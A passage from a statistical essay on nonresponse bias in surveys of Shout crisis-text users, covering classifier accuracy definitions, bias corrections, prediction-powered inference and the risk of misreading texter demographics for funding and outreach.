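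The meaning of the autism figure depends on how "accuracy" is defined. Suppose first that it is the share of texters labelled correctly. A model that labelled nobody as autistic would then score 93.8%. One that identified a fifth of autistic texters, with no false positives, would score 95.1%. It would label 1.3% of texters as autistic even if the true share were 6.2% among both those who answered the survey and those who didn't. In that case the results are not evidence of survey bias. The same explanation fits the other two rows, because a model that identified half of the youngest texters and a quarter of the non-binary ones, with a few false positives, would produce the published figures.

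But Liu and colleagues say they used weighted accuracy, which they define as accuracy averaged by class. For a yes/no question, that is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A model scoring 95.3% would then have to find over 90% of autistic texters, and their true share of all conversations could be at most 1.4%, which would mean the survey bias is real and very large.

The next table applies each reading to 1,000 survey respondents, 62 of whom are autistic. The last column shows one of several possible splits.

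| | Plain accuracy | Averaged by class |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic texters found | 13 | 57 |
| Autistic texters missed | 49 | 5 |
| Others wrongly labelled autistic | 0 | 12 |
| Total labelled autistic | 13 | 69 |

Publishing the total in the last row for the real test data would be enough to settle the question. If the model labels about 1% of survey respondents as autistic, it is missing most of the autistic respondents. If it labels 6% or 7% of respondents as autistic but only 1.3% of all conversations, the two groups differ.

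The same paper's results on another task suggest that the figures may be plain accuracy after all. For sorting messages into six stages of a conversation, the paper reports a weighted accuracy of 87.75%, but the accuracies it lists for the six stages average 89.1%. If weighted accuracy were the average of the class accuracies, the two numbers should match, unless they come from different runs of the model.

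Survey respondents are also part of the dataset. About 13.75% of conversations had a completed survey, and 6.18% of those respondents reported autism, so respondents who reported autism account for 0.85% of all conversations. If at most 1.4% of all conversations are with autistic texters, no more than about 0.65% of the conversations without a completed survey can be. Mental Health Innovations puts autism at around 1% of the UK population and says that many autistic people find texting easier than talking. It would be strange if autistic people were rarer among Shout's non-respondents than in the country as a whole.

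*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the same problem when one AI model checks another's handling of customer transactions. The checking model found only about a fifth of the faults, so a reported fault rate near zero was almost no guide to how many there were.

Even with the four counts, estimates of rare traits are hard to correct. If 1% of texters were autistic and the model's specificity were 98%, there would be about 20 false alarms in 1,000 conversations and at most ten correct labels. A tiny error in the specificity would then change the estimate a lot. *Counting the Uncounted* avoids this by applying the correction only to the crash reports most likely to mention a pregnancy, 78% of which do. Shout could do the same with conversations that mention autism, but it would then be counting only the texters who bring up their autism.

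### Better ways to find out

The simplest improvement is to ask a random sample and try hard to get answers from all of them. Shout can already send every texter a survey link, so it could choose one conversation in 20 at random and end it with an automated question that the texter answers with a single digit. This wouldn't break Shout's promise never to contact people first, and someone who fell asleep could still reply in the morning. Cahn writes that a randomised follow-up isn't possible because Shout is anonymous, but that is true only for researchers, who don't have the phone numbers.

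Some people won't reply, but the service can calculate how much they could change the result. At present 10.2% of conversations have an answer, and 85% of the answers are positive. If every missing answer were "no", 9% of texters would have found their conversation helpful, and if every one were "yes", 98% would. Suppose Shout asked 3,000 randomly chosen texters and 1,800 replied, 1,260 of them positively. The same calculation would give limits of 42% and 82%. This range is still wide, but it requires no assumption about the people who didn't reply. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong show that model predictions can narrow such limits. In experiments based on real customer-service chats, their ranges were about 89% narrower than those without predictions, provided the shadow variable assumption held.

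A service can also combine a random sample with a model, a method called prediction-powered inference. The model predicts an answer for every conversation, and the sample shows how far its total is off:

estimate = predicted share for the rest + (true share in the sample − predicted share in the sample)

Suppose 500 randomly chosen texters all answer, and 350 (70%) found their conversation helpful. The model labels 320 of the 500 conversations (64%) helpful, which is six points too low. It also labels 62% of 10,000 other conversations helpful, and adding the six points gives an estimate of 68%. If the model labels 450 of the 500 conversations correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 2.9 points, compared with 4.0 points for the sample alone. Reaching 2.9 points without the model would take nearly twice as many answers.

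If the model were right about only 80% of texters, it would hardly help, but it wouldn't bias the result, because the method uses the sample to measure the model's errors directly. Chen, Lu and colleagues show that with a random sample, this method gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

The sample must be random, though. *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (2025) states the simple formula for answers that are missing completely at random, which Shout's are not. Applied to Shout's existing survey, the formula would give about 64%, because the model's predicted share matches the true share among respondents and so needs no correction. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 46% from the same data. These two standard methods differ by 18 points because they make different assumptions about the people who didn't answer, and more survey data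 of the same kind would not show which estimate is closer.

The sample can include a larger share of some groups than others. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) traces the method partly to survey sampling and describes studies that collect answers in waves, with the second wave aimed at people likely to have extreme values. Shout could survey a larger share of texters whose conversations broke off, since it knows least about them, and give each of their answers less weight in the total.

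### Texters are not the UK population

Even a perfect estimate for all texters would describe only people who text Shout. Liu and colleagues suggest that the growing dataset is increasingly valuable for understanding the mental health of the UK population. To use it for that purpose, a researcher would also need to know which people in the UK contact Shout, and analysing the conversations cannot show this.

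For example, Mental Health Innovations reports that the share of texters aged 13 or under rose from 7% to 13% after Shout's launch, and attributes the growth to a series of viral TikTok posts in January 2022. Shout took 5,200 conversations in one day. These children may have needed help badly, but the rise mainly shows that more of them had heard of Shout, not that children's mental health had got worse.

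Imperial College London's *Help is just a text away*, published in 2024 with Mental Health Innovations, reports that 19% of Shout's texters are autistic, compared with an estimated 1% to 2% of people in England, and that 41% identify as LGBTQ+, compared with 3%. It presents these differences as a sign of Shout's value to people who feel underserved by other services. That may be true, but the report applies survey respondents' answers to all texters and then compares texters with everybody in England. The summary refers to "texters surveyed" for autism, but the main text drops "surveyed". Shout's texters are also much younger than the general population, and young people are more likely to identify as LGBTQ+, so people of the same age would be a fairer comparison.

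Some published totals are survey shares applied to all texters. Mental Health Innovations says that its first two million conversations included around 255,000 members of the LGBTQ+ community. It couldn't have counted them, because most texters never stated their sexuality or gender. The figure is close to the result of applying the survey's 38% share to all 675,000 people who had texted. Cahn's analysis suggests that gay, lesbian and bisexual texters are more likely than others to answer the survey, in which case the real number is lower.

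According to Imperial College London, local health commissioners said that data from Shout were important for future funding decisions, and national officials use them in making policy. The report gives the share of texters who found their conversation helpful as 83%. If a commissioner pays £20 per conversation, each helpful one costs £24 at that share, but £43 if the share is 46%. A rival service that surveyed nearly all its texters and accurately reported 65% would look worse than Shout, even if it helped more people. Quoting Cahn's 46% as a fact would be just as misleading, and could cost Shout funding it deserves.

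Outreach can go wrong in the same way. In the survey, 20% of conversations are with people who aren't female, but the share is 26% if Cahn's corrected figure is right. A charity that relied on the survey might pay for a campaign to persuade men to text when some of them already text but don't answer the questionnaire. For autism, the survey share of 19% would mean about 228,000 of Shout's 1.2 million texters, but if autistic texters were five times over-represented among respondents, the number would be about 46,000. Training every volunteer to support autistic texters might be worthwhile in either case, but a specialist team large enough for 228,000 texters would be much larger than needed for 46,000.
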